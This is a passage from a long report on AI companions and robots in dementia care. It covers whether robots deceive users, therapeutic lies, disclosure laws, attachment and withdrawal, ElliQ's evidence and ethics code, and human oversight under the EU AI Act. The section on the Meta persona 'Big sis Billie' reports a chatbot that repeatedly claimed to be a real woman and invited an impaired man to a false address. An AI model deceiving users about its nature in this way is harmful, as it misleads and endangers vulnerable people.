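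Sparrow could also reply that these trials measured the wrong benefit. His premise concerns people who benefit significantly, and he had in mind companionship and the sense that something cares about you. A person can enjoy fifteen minutes with a toy without any illusion, but it is harder to see how she could feel loved by a machine she firmly believes feels nothing. This reply has more force against talking companions than against PARO. Developers could test it by giving some users a companion that says "I missed you" and others one that is identical except that it never claims to have feelings. If both groups were equally content, developers would have no good reason to keep the false claims.

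#### Whether a pleasant false belief is bad

Sparrow thinks people want actual affection from a friend or a pet, not just the feeling of receiving it. He adds that we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world as it is. The philosopher Russell Blackford replied in 2012 that a little sentimentality harms nobody. The appeal to duty also works badly for people with severe dementia, because they can't have a duty to keep track of reality when they are no longer able to.

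The claim about what people want is harder to dismiss. A man whose friends secretly despise him seems to have a worse life than he thinks, even if he never finds out. In Dworkin's terms, Sparrow is describing a critical interest, which dementia does not remove. Dresser would look at how the belief affects the person now. Irene, in her sixth year with the companion, settles at night when she hears the voice. Taking it away would make her nights worse without giving her a true friend.

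In June 2020, Berridge and colleagues surveyed members of an online research panel run from Oregon, the same 825 people whose views on safeguards informed the Let's Talk Tech application. Respondents saw pictures of two companion robots, one of them ElliQ. The researchers then asked them to imagine having dementia and to rate how comfortable they would feel if their main support person let them believe an artificial companion was human. Of those who answered, 43.6% were very uncomfortable, 25.7% were somewhat uncomfortable, and 8.8% were very comfortable. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were uncomfortable to some degree, compared with 64% of younger people. Women were less comfortable than men, but having memory problems made no clear difference.

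Most people, then, would rather not have this done to them, which supports Sparrow's view that such a belief is bad for the person who has it. The result is limited, though, because about 95% of the sample was white, most had degrees, and none was known to have dementia. They also answered before fluent language-model companions existed. The question was about mistaking a machine for a human, which is a much larger mistake than believing that a toy seal is fond of you. Berridge and colleagues report that, in written comments, many respondents found it hard to predict how they would feel, and 16 thought they would no longer care.

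Another survey, *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, found far less worry. When asked an open question about ethical concerns with companion robots, only 20 of 67 younger adults raised any. Deception and reduced human contact came up most often, and some participants set aside their own objection as long as the robot soothed or stimulated a relative. Open questions usually turn up fewer concerns than direct ones. Still, people may accept for a parent what they would refuse for themselves, and surrogates should check whether they are doing so before approving a companion.

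#### Who is responsible for it

People see minds in all sorts of things, as makers can point out, and Wang and colleagues agree that people without dementia also attribute feelings to robots. But the makers and programmers of these machines did a good deal to encourage it. Many of the robots have the large eyes and round faces that make people want to look after babies. One team programmed a humanoid robot to sway slightly while silent, so that it would seem to breathe. Another robot, called Ryan, told people that it was hungry, and whoever wrote that line could have foreseen that it would confuse them. One user said they would have liked to take Ryan out to dinner, "but she wasn't hungry".

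Carers contribute too. Thirteen of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In eight they explained what it was, and in five they kept up the illusion. Some did both, such as the staff in the Canadian hospital who explained PARO's sensors to Max but also told him that it probably liked him. None of the 26 studies reported a conversation afterwards to clear up misunderstandings. Wang and colleagues recommend introducing a robot by what it does, without technical detail, and then following the person's own interpretation without adding to it. On this advice, a carer need not correct a resident who calls the robot cat hers, but shouldn't tell the resident that the cat has missed her.

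Sparrow's conclusion is therefore too strong for a robotic cat that someone strokes for the feel of it, which may require no false belief. It is much more convincing for a companion sold as a friend, whose maker writes or trains its expressions of affection and earns money for as long as the user values them. There may also be no carer in the room to offer an explanation.

### Lies told for a person's own good

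Carers were deceiving people with dementia long before companion robots existed. A therapeutic lie is a falsehood told to a person with dementia for that person's benefit, usually to prevent distress. If a woman asks for her mother, who died thirty years ago, the truth may make her grieve as if she were hearing it for the first time, and ten minutes later she may ask again. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, give "they'll come tomorrow" as a typical reply.

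Dresser, who argued that directives like Margo's should sometimes give way, ranked such practices in a 2021 article. The mildest are distraction, redirection, and going along with a belief the person already has, as when a care worker lets a resident go on thinking she is his office assistant. Deceptive claims and outright lies are the most serious, and Dresser accepts them only as a last resort to protect someone from physical or psychological harm. In one case, a woman became upset whenever her husband said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping, and she expected him back soon.

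Fake bus stops are difficult to rank ethically. A care home in Düsseldorf put one outside its building in the 2000s, and homes in other countries copied it. A resident who is determined to go home sits down at the stop. After a while a worker joins her and suggests coffee indoors while they wait, and by then she has often forgotten where she was going. This is kinder than a locked door or a struggle in the corridor. But the home has prepared the deception in advance for every resident, whereas Dresser would have a carer try honest distraction with this resident first. In England, the stop could also hide evidence that a home is detaining someone, because waiting for a bus home expresses a wish to leave.

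Carers in several countries accept some lying. When the psychologist Ian James and colleagues surveyed 112 care staff in England in 2006, nearly all said they lied to residents. Cox and colleagues recount that Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen found five kinds of "informal restraint" in Norwegian nursing homes: white lies, diversion, pressure, offers and threats. Staff there also seated residents in deep, low chairs from which they could not get up. The uses of lying that Cox and colleagues list, some of them drawn from research on Italian nurses, include getting someone to take medicine and saving time on explanations. Only some of these uses are for the resident's benefit.

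Carers also present robots in different ways. According to Wang and colleagues, staff in a Swedish study told residents that a cat was a robotic pet and not a live animal, while staff in a Japanese study treated a robot as a human baby. This difference may not be cultural, since staff in a single Danish study introduced the same robot seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times as "it". The studies also differed in their research questions and machines, so they cannot show that carers in one country tolerate deception more than those in another.

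People with dementia have been consulted less often. In a 2011 English interview study by Anna Day and colleagues, participants with dementia considered lies acceptable if told in the person's best interests, and it mattered greatly whether the person would realise they were being lied to. These views support some therapeutic lying, but the participants were thinking of human carers.

#### Whether a machine may tell them

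The case for therapeutic lies depends on who tells them. A worker who has known Irene for two years can see from her face whether she is lucid today. The worker knows that answering "tomorrow" will calm Irene and that a story about a delayed train would not. She can stop if the lie goes wrong, and her manager can ask her why she told it. A companion machine would have to make the same judgement from speech and perhaps a camera. On a lucid morning, Irene would recognise the lie and might reasonably stop believing what the machine tells her about her medication.

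Scale makes this worse, because a care worker's lie affects one resident, while a company's decision to let its product lie affects every user. Cox and colleagues add that a particular lie may work less well the more often a carer uses it, so a robot would need the freedom to invent new ones. A developer that gave its companion this freedom would be training it to find the lies that work best on confused people, and a company that sells subscriptions could easily misuse that skill.

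A companion machine may, however, have less reason to deceive than a human carer. Tired people lie to save time, and Cox and colleagues note that a lack of resources causes some of the deception in care. A machine does not tire of answering the same question twenty times, so it can stay at the mild end of Dresser's ranking for far longer than a person could. If Irene asks when her mother is coming, the companion can ask what her mother was like, or play a song that she used to sing. Current language models do this well, and neither response requires a false statement.

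The hard case is when redirection has failed and Irene is crying at the front door at three in the morning. A good care worker might well lie to her. The companion could instead say, truthfully, that nobody is coming tonight and that it is going to ring her daughter. If the daughter decides to say "tomorrow", the lie comes from someone who knows Irene and can hear how she takes it. If nobody answers, the objection to the machine lying is weaker, but having no person to call is the more serious failure.

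Advance permission would change this somewhat. While she still has capacity, Irene could write that she would rather hear a comforting falsehood than learn again that her mother is dead, and that she does not mind whether a person or a machine tells it. She might equally write the opposite. Most people in the survey by Berridge and colleagues would not want a carer to let them mistake a machine for a human. Developers therefore should not assume they have such permission, and a surrogate who gives it on Irene's behalf should have some evidence that she would have agreed.

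### A chatbot that claimed to be real

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, began packing to visit a friend in New York City. The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had adapted from an earlier one made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. His wife was alarmed because a stroke almost ten years earlier had left him impaired and he had recently got lost while walking near home, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*.

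Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), published in August, reports that the chatbot repeatedly assured him in romantic messages that it was a real woman. It invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, and fell in a car park near Rutgers University. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that he injured his head and neck and died in hospital three days later.

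The man was on the errand when he fell because the chatbot had made false claims to him about what it was and where it lived. It did not directly cause the fall, and a man in his condition might have fallen on another errand. The chat had carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen, and everything the chatbot later said about itself contradicted it.

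Meta would not comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people, according to the Reuters report that RNZ (2025) republished. Meta said only that the persona was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be. The man's daughter said she could understand a company trying to grab a user's attention, "but for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the company.

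The official response focused mainly on children. Reuters had also obtained internal Meta standards that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senators demanded an investigation. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots. These steps were reasonable, but none dealt specifically with adults who, like Wongbandue, cannot reliably tell that a chatbot is lying.

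### Disclosure to someone who forgets

Disclosure laws are generally written for users who understand a notice and remember it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people are told, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Providers are exempt if this is obvious, given the circumstances, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

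Irene's companion looks like a lamp. Its maker could argue that no reasonably observant person would take it for a woman, and so give no notice. If the maker did give notice, a clear statement on the day of installation would seem to be enough, even though Irene would not start hearing her sister's voice until three years later. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, to the extent that the system is also intended for them. A provider could therefore point to a disclaimer like the one on ElliQ's website and disregard vulnerable customers it actually has.

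California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has a similar gap. The operator of a companion chatbot must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default repeat the notice at least every three hours. It does not have to do this for an adult with dementia, even if it knows about the diagnosis. In a case like Wongbandue's, a company could argue that the notice at the top of the chat was enough for a reasonable person.

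New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, suits forgetful users better because it requires reminders for everyone. The operator must give one at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. But a reminder at nine in the morning is unlikely to help Irene at six in the evening. More frequent reminders might frighten her, as repeated requests for consent can.

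A company can't know the mind of every customer, which is a practical argument for the reasonable-person standard, but European consumer law already addresses this problem. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, if a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the decisions of an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity or age, a court judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. A company that markets companions to people in their eighties who live alone can foresee that some will develop dementia. If Article 50 were applied in the same way, the test would be what is obvious to an average user with dementia.

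Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the objective or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban does not rely on a reasonable-person test. Because a harmful effect is enough, a company cannot avoid the ban by saying it meant no harm. A chatbot that persuaded an impaired man in Europe to travel alone at night to a false address could plausibly fall under it. The company's best defence would be that the chatbot flirted with everybody and so did not exploit his impairment in particular.

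Most deception by companions does much less damage than that. Mistaking a lamp for her sister every evening probably causes Irene no "significant harm" in the Act's sense, even if she would have hated the idea when she was well. Another recital says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, for instance treatment given with the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative. A care home could therefore probably continue PARO sessions as therapy, even for residents who think the seal is alive.

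For a user who forgets, how the companion behaves when she is confused matters more than what a notice said. If a user named Irene calls her companion, a talking lamp, by her sister's name, it can answer "I'm the lamp, Irene, the talking one" in a voice that nobody would mistake for a relative's, without adding that her sister is dead.

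## Attachment to AI companions and their withdrawal

Attachment is an emotional bond to a companion that makes its absence distressing, and it does not require a false belief about what the companion is. Irene's companion might tell her every evening that it is the lamp, and she might believe it every time but still cry when somebody takes it away. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a chatbot service that shut down. Users often described the loss as a death, yet they also tried to recreate their companions on other platforms, which only makes sense if they knew the companions were software. Deception can also happen without attachment, as when a resident who dislikes cats mistakes a robotic cat for a live one and is glad when it goes.

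### Attachment, engagement, trust and dependence

Companies usually report engagement, which is how much someone uses a companion, because software can count interactions or minutes automatically. Trust is a readiness to rely on what the companion says or does. Dependence is needing the companion to feel all right or get through an ordinary day. Someone who would miss the companion for a week and then fill her mornings with something else is attached but not dependent.

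Researchers do not always separate trust, engagement, attachment and dependence. In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) write that "trust" in ElliQ can be classified by how often, how consistently and how deeply the user talks to it, but these are measures of engagement. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used separate questionnaires for trust and emotional dependence and measured use in minutes. Their dependence scale covers both distress at separation from a chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it measures attachment and dependence together.

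These measures work badly in dementia. If Irene asks the lamp what day it is, forgets, and asks eleven more times, her measured engagement rises. By her sixth year she hardly speaks and can no longer answer a questionnaire. She would appear indifferent by an engagement count, although she still looks for the voice at night. The best evidence of her attachment would be a carer's record of what she does when the companion is absent, such as searching for it or sleeping badly. Researchers cannot get this evidence if they take their last measurement on the day they take the robot away.

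### Whether to welcome attachment

One argument for attachment is that many older people have already lost a great deal. OPB describes a widow on the Washington coast who sometimes asks her ElliQ to go out for coffee. The device plays café music and shows gondolas on its screen while she sips her own drink at home. She knows she is not in Venice, but if she looks forward to these outings, they give her something she would not get from having a drink alone.

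A user who is fond of a companion may also tell it things she would not call anyone about. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of ElliQ's maker, described one such user in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. She repeatedly told the device that she felt unwell, and it asked her permission to tell her contact person. She went to the emergency room, where doctors treated a urinary infection that had become sepsis. When severe dementia leaves a person with few comforts, it would be harsh to withhold one because it comes from a machine.

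This case rests on the empirical premises that the bond continues to benefit the person after the novelty wears off and that the companion adds to the company they would otherwise have.

Opponents' first worry is that AI companions displace human contact. Whether they do depends on how the person would otherwise spend the time. A woman who would otherwise watch television alone loses little by talking to an AI companion. But when someone has dementia, other people often decide how much company she gets. Her daughter may call less often because the companion's notifications reassure her, and a survey that asked the mother about her own habits would miss this.

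Attachment also gives the maker leverage. Irene's daughter will probably pay a higher subscription, or accept another monitoring function, if the alternative is her mother searching the room for the companion at night. This objection holds only if makers use that leverage, and whether they do depends on their finances as well as their intentions.

Another objection to attachment is that people grieve when they lose the companion. This objection depends on companions disappearing fairly often and on the distress outweighing the earlier comfort. People also grieve for dogs and friends, and few conclude that they should never have had any. However, unlike a dog's death, the end of a service is a business decision, and the company can choose how to carry it out. Grief is therefore a stronger argument against careless withdrawal than against attachment itself.

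### What ElliQ users report

The main outcome paper on ElliQ, by Broadbent and colleagues, covers fifteen programmes in the United States and Canada, including family medicine clinics and Meals on Wheels, that gave the device to older people for free. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered a survey, on average more than nine months after registering. Among respondents, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better. Only 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people, the result most relevant to displacement.

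These figures show that many continuing users like the device, but they are weak evidence that it reduces loneliness. The survey had no comparison group. It included only people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, which leaves out those who gave up early, and respondents had used it on more days than non-respondents. ElliQ also presented the survey itself, so users who were fond of it may have been reluctant to report that it had not helped.

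The lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent, told Oitzman and Demaitre that the company had primarily run the study, and two of its employees, Skuler and Gili Ilan, are among the paper's eight authors. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* reports the same number of responses but a more favorable result, with ElliQ reducing loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The company may have counted milder answers as improvement. The paper openly counts them for quality of life, where including people who answered "somewhat better" raises the figure from 74% to 90%.

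New York's Office for the Aging gives a similar figure of 95%, based on 107 users, some of whom were also among the 173. Broadbent and colleagues call it a "95% reduction in loneliness", but Fortune (2023) reports that 95% of users said their loneliness had fallen. That is a much weaker claim, because each person's improvement could be slight.

Baycrest has already run a better test, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*. The trial enrolled 54 people aged 70 and over who lived alone, although the researchers had hoped for 100. It randomly assigned them to receive ElliQ for eight weeks, either immediately or after an eight-week wait. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 18 out of 30 on a common test of memory and reasoning, so some people with mild dementia could take part. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

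### Other robots and chatbots

Studies of other robots have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. The study found significant effects on loneliness, isolation and depression compared with the other half. A pilot with 15 users of LOVOT, the wheeled companion robot, also found improvement but had no comparison group. Some groups of users of Hyodol, the South Korean talking doll, became slightly less lonely, but the changes were not statistically significant.

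Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo either to four weeks with a small robot called BOCCO emo or to a control group. The robot reminded them of daily tasks and connected them with human operators or relatives for conversation. Even though the trial was randomised, any benefit could have come from those people rather than the robot. For someone like Irene, a robot that connects her with family might be the best kind of companion, since she would be growing attached to her daughter's messages.

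There is even less evidence on language-model companions for people with cognitive impairment. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) reports a study with 17 older people in London and eight outpatients in Osaka who had mild cognitive impairment, a decline less severe than dementia. Participants saw some value in the companionship but worried about slow replies, privacy and the replacement of human contact. The study examined whether they found the robot acceptable, not whether it made them less lonely.

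AI companions for people with dementia are arriving before trials have tested their effects. In *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026), the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler described Amical AI, a telephone from Quebec that connects people with dementia to an AI agent, and warned that the agent will sound like a real person. No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether a language-model companion reduces loneliness in people with dementia, or what happens when someone removes it.

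In the largest experiment on dependence, by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants' average age was 40, and the experiment did not involve people with dementia. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI.

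On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence. This is consistent with the fear that chatbots displace human company, but the researchers did not assign how long people talked, and lonely people may have talked more. At average levels of use, people assigned to a voice chatbot were less dependent than people assigned to a text one, though this advantage faded among heavier users.

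Only some of this applies to eldercare. Older participants tended to become more dependent, but that analysis was exploratory, and almost nobody in the trial can have been close to Irene's age. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, whereas New York's ElliQ users averaged 33.6 interactions. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now out of date.

An automated classifier flagged the engaging voice for ignoring the user's boundaries, for instance by missing signs of discomfort, in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they finished speaking. Makers of companions for people with dementia should worry most about this result, because someone with dementia who needs ten seconds to find a word would suffer more from being cut off than a 40-year-old would.

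### ElliQ's rules against dependence

Berlinger and colleagues reproduce Intuition Robotics' public code of ethics for ElliQ in their August 2026 analysis for the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. Skuler and Ilan also co-wrote this analysis, though a foundation grant to three of the other authors paid for the work.

The code states that ElliQ limits how many times a day it approaches the user, creates opportunities for contact with other people, and never exploits the relationship to upsell products or services. These rules are sensible, but how much they protect users depends on whether an outsider could tell if the company broke them.

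The code gives no number for its limit on how often the lamp may speak first, so a relative could easily keep a weekly count but could not use it to prove a breach. The limit matters to users as well as critics. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites studies in which people found unprompted behaviour intrusive or patronising.

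A tester could also easily observe the prompts to contact people by living with an ElliQ and noting each suggestion to ring a friend. To find out whether the prompts work, a public payer would have to compare calls and visits before and after the device arrived, including those that relatives started. If a user rings her daughter twice as often but her daughter stops visiting on Sundays, the device's own records will show the extra calls but not the lost visits.

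A tester could check the ban on upselling in the same way, by listening for sales talk. However, the ban covers only part of the leverage that attachment gives the company. It could still raise the price Irene's daughter pays, or offer the state a new monitoring function, without selling Irene anything. The code also describes ElliQ's companionship as free from commercial interests, which cannot be quite true of a subscription product.

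Other commitments are harder to check from outside. The company has not published its internal guide to ElliQ's persona, which describes what the device would never say or do, even at the user's request. Skuler has written that the company preferred a code to an internal "ethics police" that must approve every feature. A small company has reasons to avoid that bureaucracy, but without it or an outside auditor, a busy team could gradually relax the limits without anyone noticing.

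Berlinger and colleagues take the rule on human connection to mean that it is ethically unsound to use metrics or marketing that put interaction with the AI ahead of interaction with people. Yet the company's website uses the number of daily interactions as a selling point. This doesn't prove a breach, because users may start many of these interactions, but it does show that high engagement helps sell the product. The company therefore has a reason to set a high limit on how often the AI starts an interaction, and it could publish that limit with little difficulty.

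### What happens when companions disappear

Do and colleagues analysed Reddit posts from before and after 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a platform changed or ended its users' companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately afterwards. The rise was larger on several measures when the change removed features that sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

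These results are based on posts from an online community that discusses chatbots, not on diagnoses of its members. Except for closures and loss of access, the researchers included only events that users had visibly objected to, so the average probably overstates reactions to routine updates. Still, someone who cannot understand the change would probably not find it easier than these users did.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. Irene would forget the warning or hear it as new bad news each time. So the notice should go to her surrogate and carers, who can plan for the ending, and a familiar person should be with her at the hours when the companion used to speak.

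In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar ask whether the developer, the care home or the staff should answer for a companion robot's emotional effects on people with dementia. They worry that in practice nobody will. The fairest general rule is that whoever decides to remove a companion should arrange and pay for a gentle ending, though this works better in some cases than in others.

#### The trial or the subscription ends

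Researchers commonly take the device away when a trial ends. In the Baycrest trial, the first group had to return their ElliQs in week 9. OPB reports that 20 older people in rural Washington State received theirs free for a year in a pilot project. Baycrest allowed substitute decision-makers to consent, so a participant might not have remembered that the robot was on loan.

In the Baycrest design, the first group lived without the device for eight weeks and then answered some of the same questions again, which could show whether removal left them worse off than before they had it. Researchers owe every participant with dementia at least this much follow-up. They should also decide beforehand what to do for anyone who becomes attached and, where possible, budget for that person to keep the device. Otherwise, staff can reduce the hours of use over several weeks while someone the participant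 knows takes over part of the routine. A surrogate should ask about these plans before signing, because the participant's best interests include their welfare in the weeks after the trial.

A lapsed subscription could be more abrupt, though there seems to be no published case involving a person with dementia. If the daughter's bank card expires, a payment notice on the screen will mean nothing to Irene. The company should give her a grace period and call a named contact. When a public payer stops funding the companion because she has moved into a care home, it should cover a few more weeks while the home works out what she needs.

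In Irene's case, the home objects to the microphone, but the voice settles her at night. The maker could offer a version with no microphone or camera that plays familiar greetings quietly at bedtime. She would keep the comfort, and her roommate would not be recorded. Her surrogate would still need to check that hearing a voice that never answers doesn't upset her.

#### The company closes or changes the companion

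Do and colleagues describe research by Cagiltay and colleagues on the shutdown of Moxie, a talking robot for children. The abrupt shutdown left families with emotional and technical burdens, and the researchers argued for planned endings with proper communication and some form of closure. A family caring for someone with dementia would need the same, but a bankrupt company may have no staff left to provide it. Before they buy, public payers should therefore require that basic functions work without the company's servers or that the company set aside money for a final period of service.

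*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, for services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers may not induce emotional dependence that damages a user's real relationships, and they must send reminders to users who seem to rely too much on the service. They must also let users copy and delete their conversations. Providers must give notice before ending a service, or announce the end promptly if advance notice is impossible. The rules set no minimum notice period.

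According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a draft also told providers to help older users name an emergency contact, who would be the obvious person to warn about a closure. The draft would have banned services that simulate an older user's relatives, including the companion with a dead husband's voice, however attached his widow had become to it.

Copies of conversations may not preserve much of a companion. While the rules were coming into force, several large Chinese providers restricted or withdrew companions that users had created. Yuan and colleagues studied discussions on the social media platform RedNote and found that people who saved their records and rebuilt a companion elsewhere did not necessarily recover the shared memories or the familiar manner. These people were mostly young and technically confident. Irene could not rebuild a companion herself, so a right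 to copy her data helps her only if somebody else will do it for her.

A companion can also change while the service continues. In 2023 the chatbot company Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users felt that their companion had become someone else and mourned it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that letting users return to the original version eased these reactions somewhat. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who thought of the old model as a friend protested.

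ElliQ's maker updates its software every three or four weeks, according to Broadbent and colleagues. Most updates are probably too small to upset anyone. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users feel a loss when a change disrupts several of the features they recognise the companion by. Irene probably recognises hers by its voice and greeting. She might not notice a new language model behind the same voice, but a new voice could seem like a stranger in her bedroom.

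The company should therefore let existing users keep the old voice, and it should tell carers the date of any noticeable change. Otherwise, a care worker who finds Irene agitated that week may test her for an infection without considering that the change to the lamp may have upset her.

#### The owner dies

A companion may hold years of private conversation when its owner dies. Clara Xie, a doctoral student in Canada, is studying with older people what should then happen to the robot and its data. "We don't know the answers," she said in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026).

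Under ElliQ's code, the device will share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. A user who has died can no longer give it, and permission to tell her daughter about an illness does not cover everything else she said. Irene's case is especially delicate because in the evenings she believed she was talking to her sister. She may have told the device what she really thought of her daughter, who now inherits the house and may ask for the recordings.

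Irene's daughter has a claim to some of the records. ElliQ can record life memories for users to share, and Irene may have made some of these for her family. The company should hand those over. It should delete the rest after a short period unless Irene left other instructions while she had capacity or a court needs the records. The best time to ask her about this is when the device arrives.

Someone else in the home may also be attached to the device. If Irene had a husband with dementia who had grown used to the lamp, it should stay on for him after her death, but it should not repeat to him what she told it in confidence.

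## What human oversight requires in a care setting

If the lamp stayed on for a husband with dementia after Irene's death, someone else would have to check that it did not repeat what she had told it in confidence, because he would not know which stories came from her private conversations. That person would need to see what the lamp said to him, recognise a breach and be able to silence the lamp.

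### Four ways to oversee a system

People can oversee an AI system in eldercare by approving its actions in advance, responding to its alerts, reviewing its records later or operating it from a distance.

Approval before action means the system proposes something and waits. Irene's companion might draft a message telling her doctor that she has missed four doses, and send it only after her daughter has read it. This is the strictest form of a human in the loop, where a person must approve or respond before the system's output takes effect. Prior approval suits messages and changes to a care plan, which can usually wait an hour. It can't work for conversation, because nobody can read each sentence before the lamp speaks it.

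When human oversight consists of responding to alerts, the software determines when to call someone, and that person decides what to do. Most fall detectors work this way. A worker who answers these alerts will soon learn how often they are false, but she will not learn about the falls the detector missed.

Reviewers can later read transcripts, watch clips or compare the system's log with the home's accident book. This is too late to help a resident who has already fallen, but it can reveal that a fall detector always misses falls beside the wardrobe, or that an AI companion has begun to interrupt its user.

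A remote operator watches or controls the system while it runs. The customer-service worker in Wuxi who saw the radar's signal and phoned the woman's family did a simple version of this job. In some services the operator speaks through the device, and the user may not know that a person is speaking.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer has to know both the machine and the resident. Leonard's bed sensor kept raising false alarms because he likes to sit on the edge of his mattress, and a worker who knew only the sensor or only Leonard could not have worked that out. An overseer also needs time to look and the authority to act. A night worker may see that a detector is far too sensitive but have no right to change the setting.

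Finally, she needs to be able to stop the system without endangering the resident. If she turns off a fall detector at two in the morning, someone has to check on the resident instead. Unplugging an AI companion stops it from talking, but does not delete the recordings on the company's server or recall messages it has already sent.

Users of most household products do much of the oversight themselves. Someone whose kettle leaks notices the puddle and returns the kettle. A person with dementia may not remember how a device behaved last week, so she can't tell whether it has changed. If an AI companion tells her to take her tablets twice, she may do so. She may also forget a fault before anyone visits, and people may not believe her if she reports it. When Irene said that somebody was listening to her, it sounded like a symptom, but she was right about the microphone.

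Residents may not call for help even after a fall, and those with dementia are the least likely to do so. Bayen and colleagues, who tested the SafelyYou fall-detection cameras in Californian dementia homes, cite a study of people over 90. Among those in institutions who had an alarm and could not get up after a fall, 94% did not use the alarm.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns several of these needs into legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar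 procedure. Under Article 14, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as care homes. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, tell the provider and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and an employer must inform its workers before using the system at their workplace. The article does not require deployers to give overseers time for the job, unless "support" includes it, so a home could train a night worker and name her as the overseer while she still has a whole floor of residents to look after.

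Someone who uses an AI system for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act. Irene's daughter therefore has no duties under Article 26, even though she may be the only person who reads the lamp's notifications.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and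 are still working on the rest.

### Whether companions and fall detectors count as high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk as a product or because of how it is used. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for products. The AI must be a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale, or impose an equivalent check.

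A fall detector seems to meet the safety condition because, under the draft, detecting situations that may lead to physical harm is a safety function. The outside assessment condition is harder to meet. A radar unit on a bathroom wall is radio equipment, and the EU directive on radio equipment lets manufacturers certify the safety of their own products. A detector sold as ordinary electronics would therefore probably not be high-risk, though this is open to dispute because the directive is stricter about some other matters. If the maker sold the same unit as a medical device in a class that needs outside assessment, it would be high-risk, even though residents would depend on it equally in both cases.

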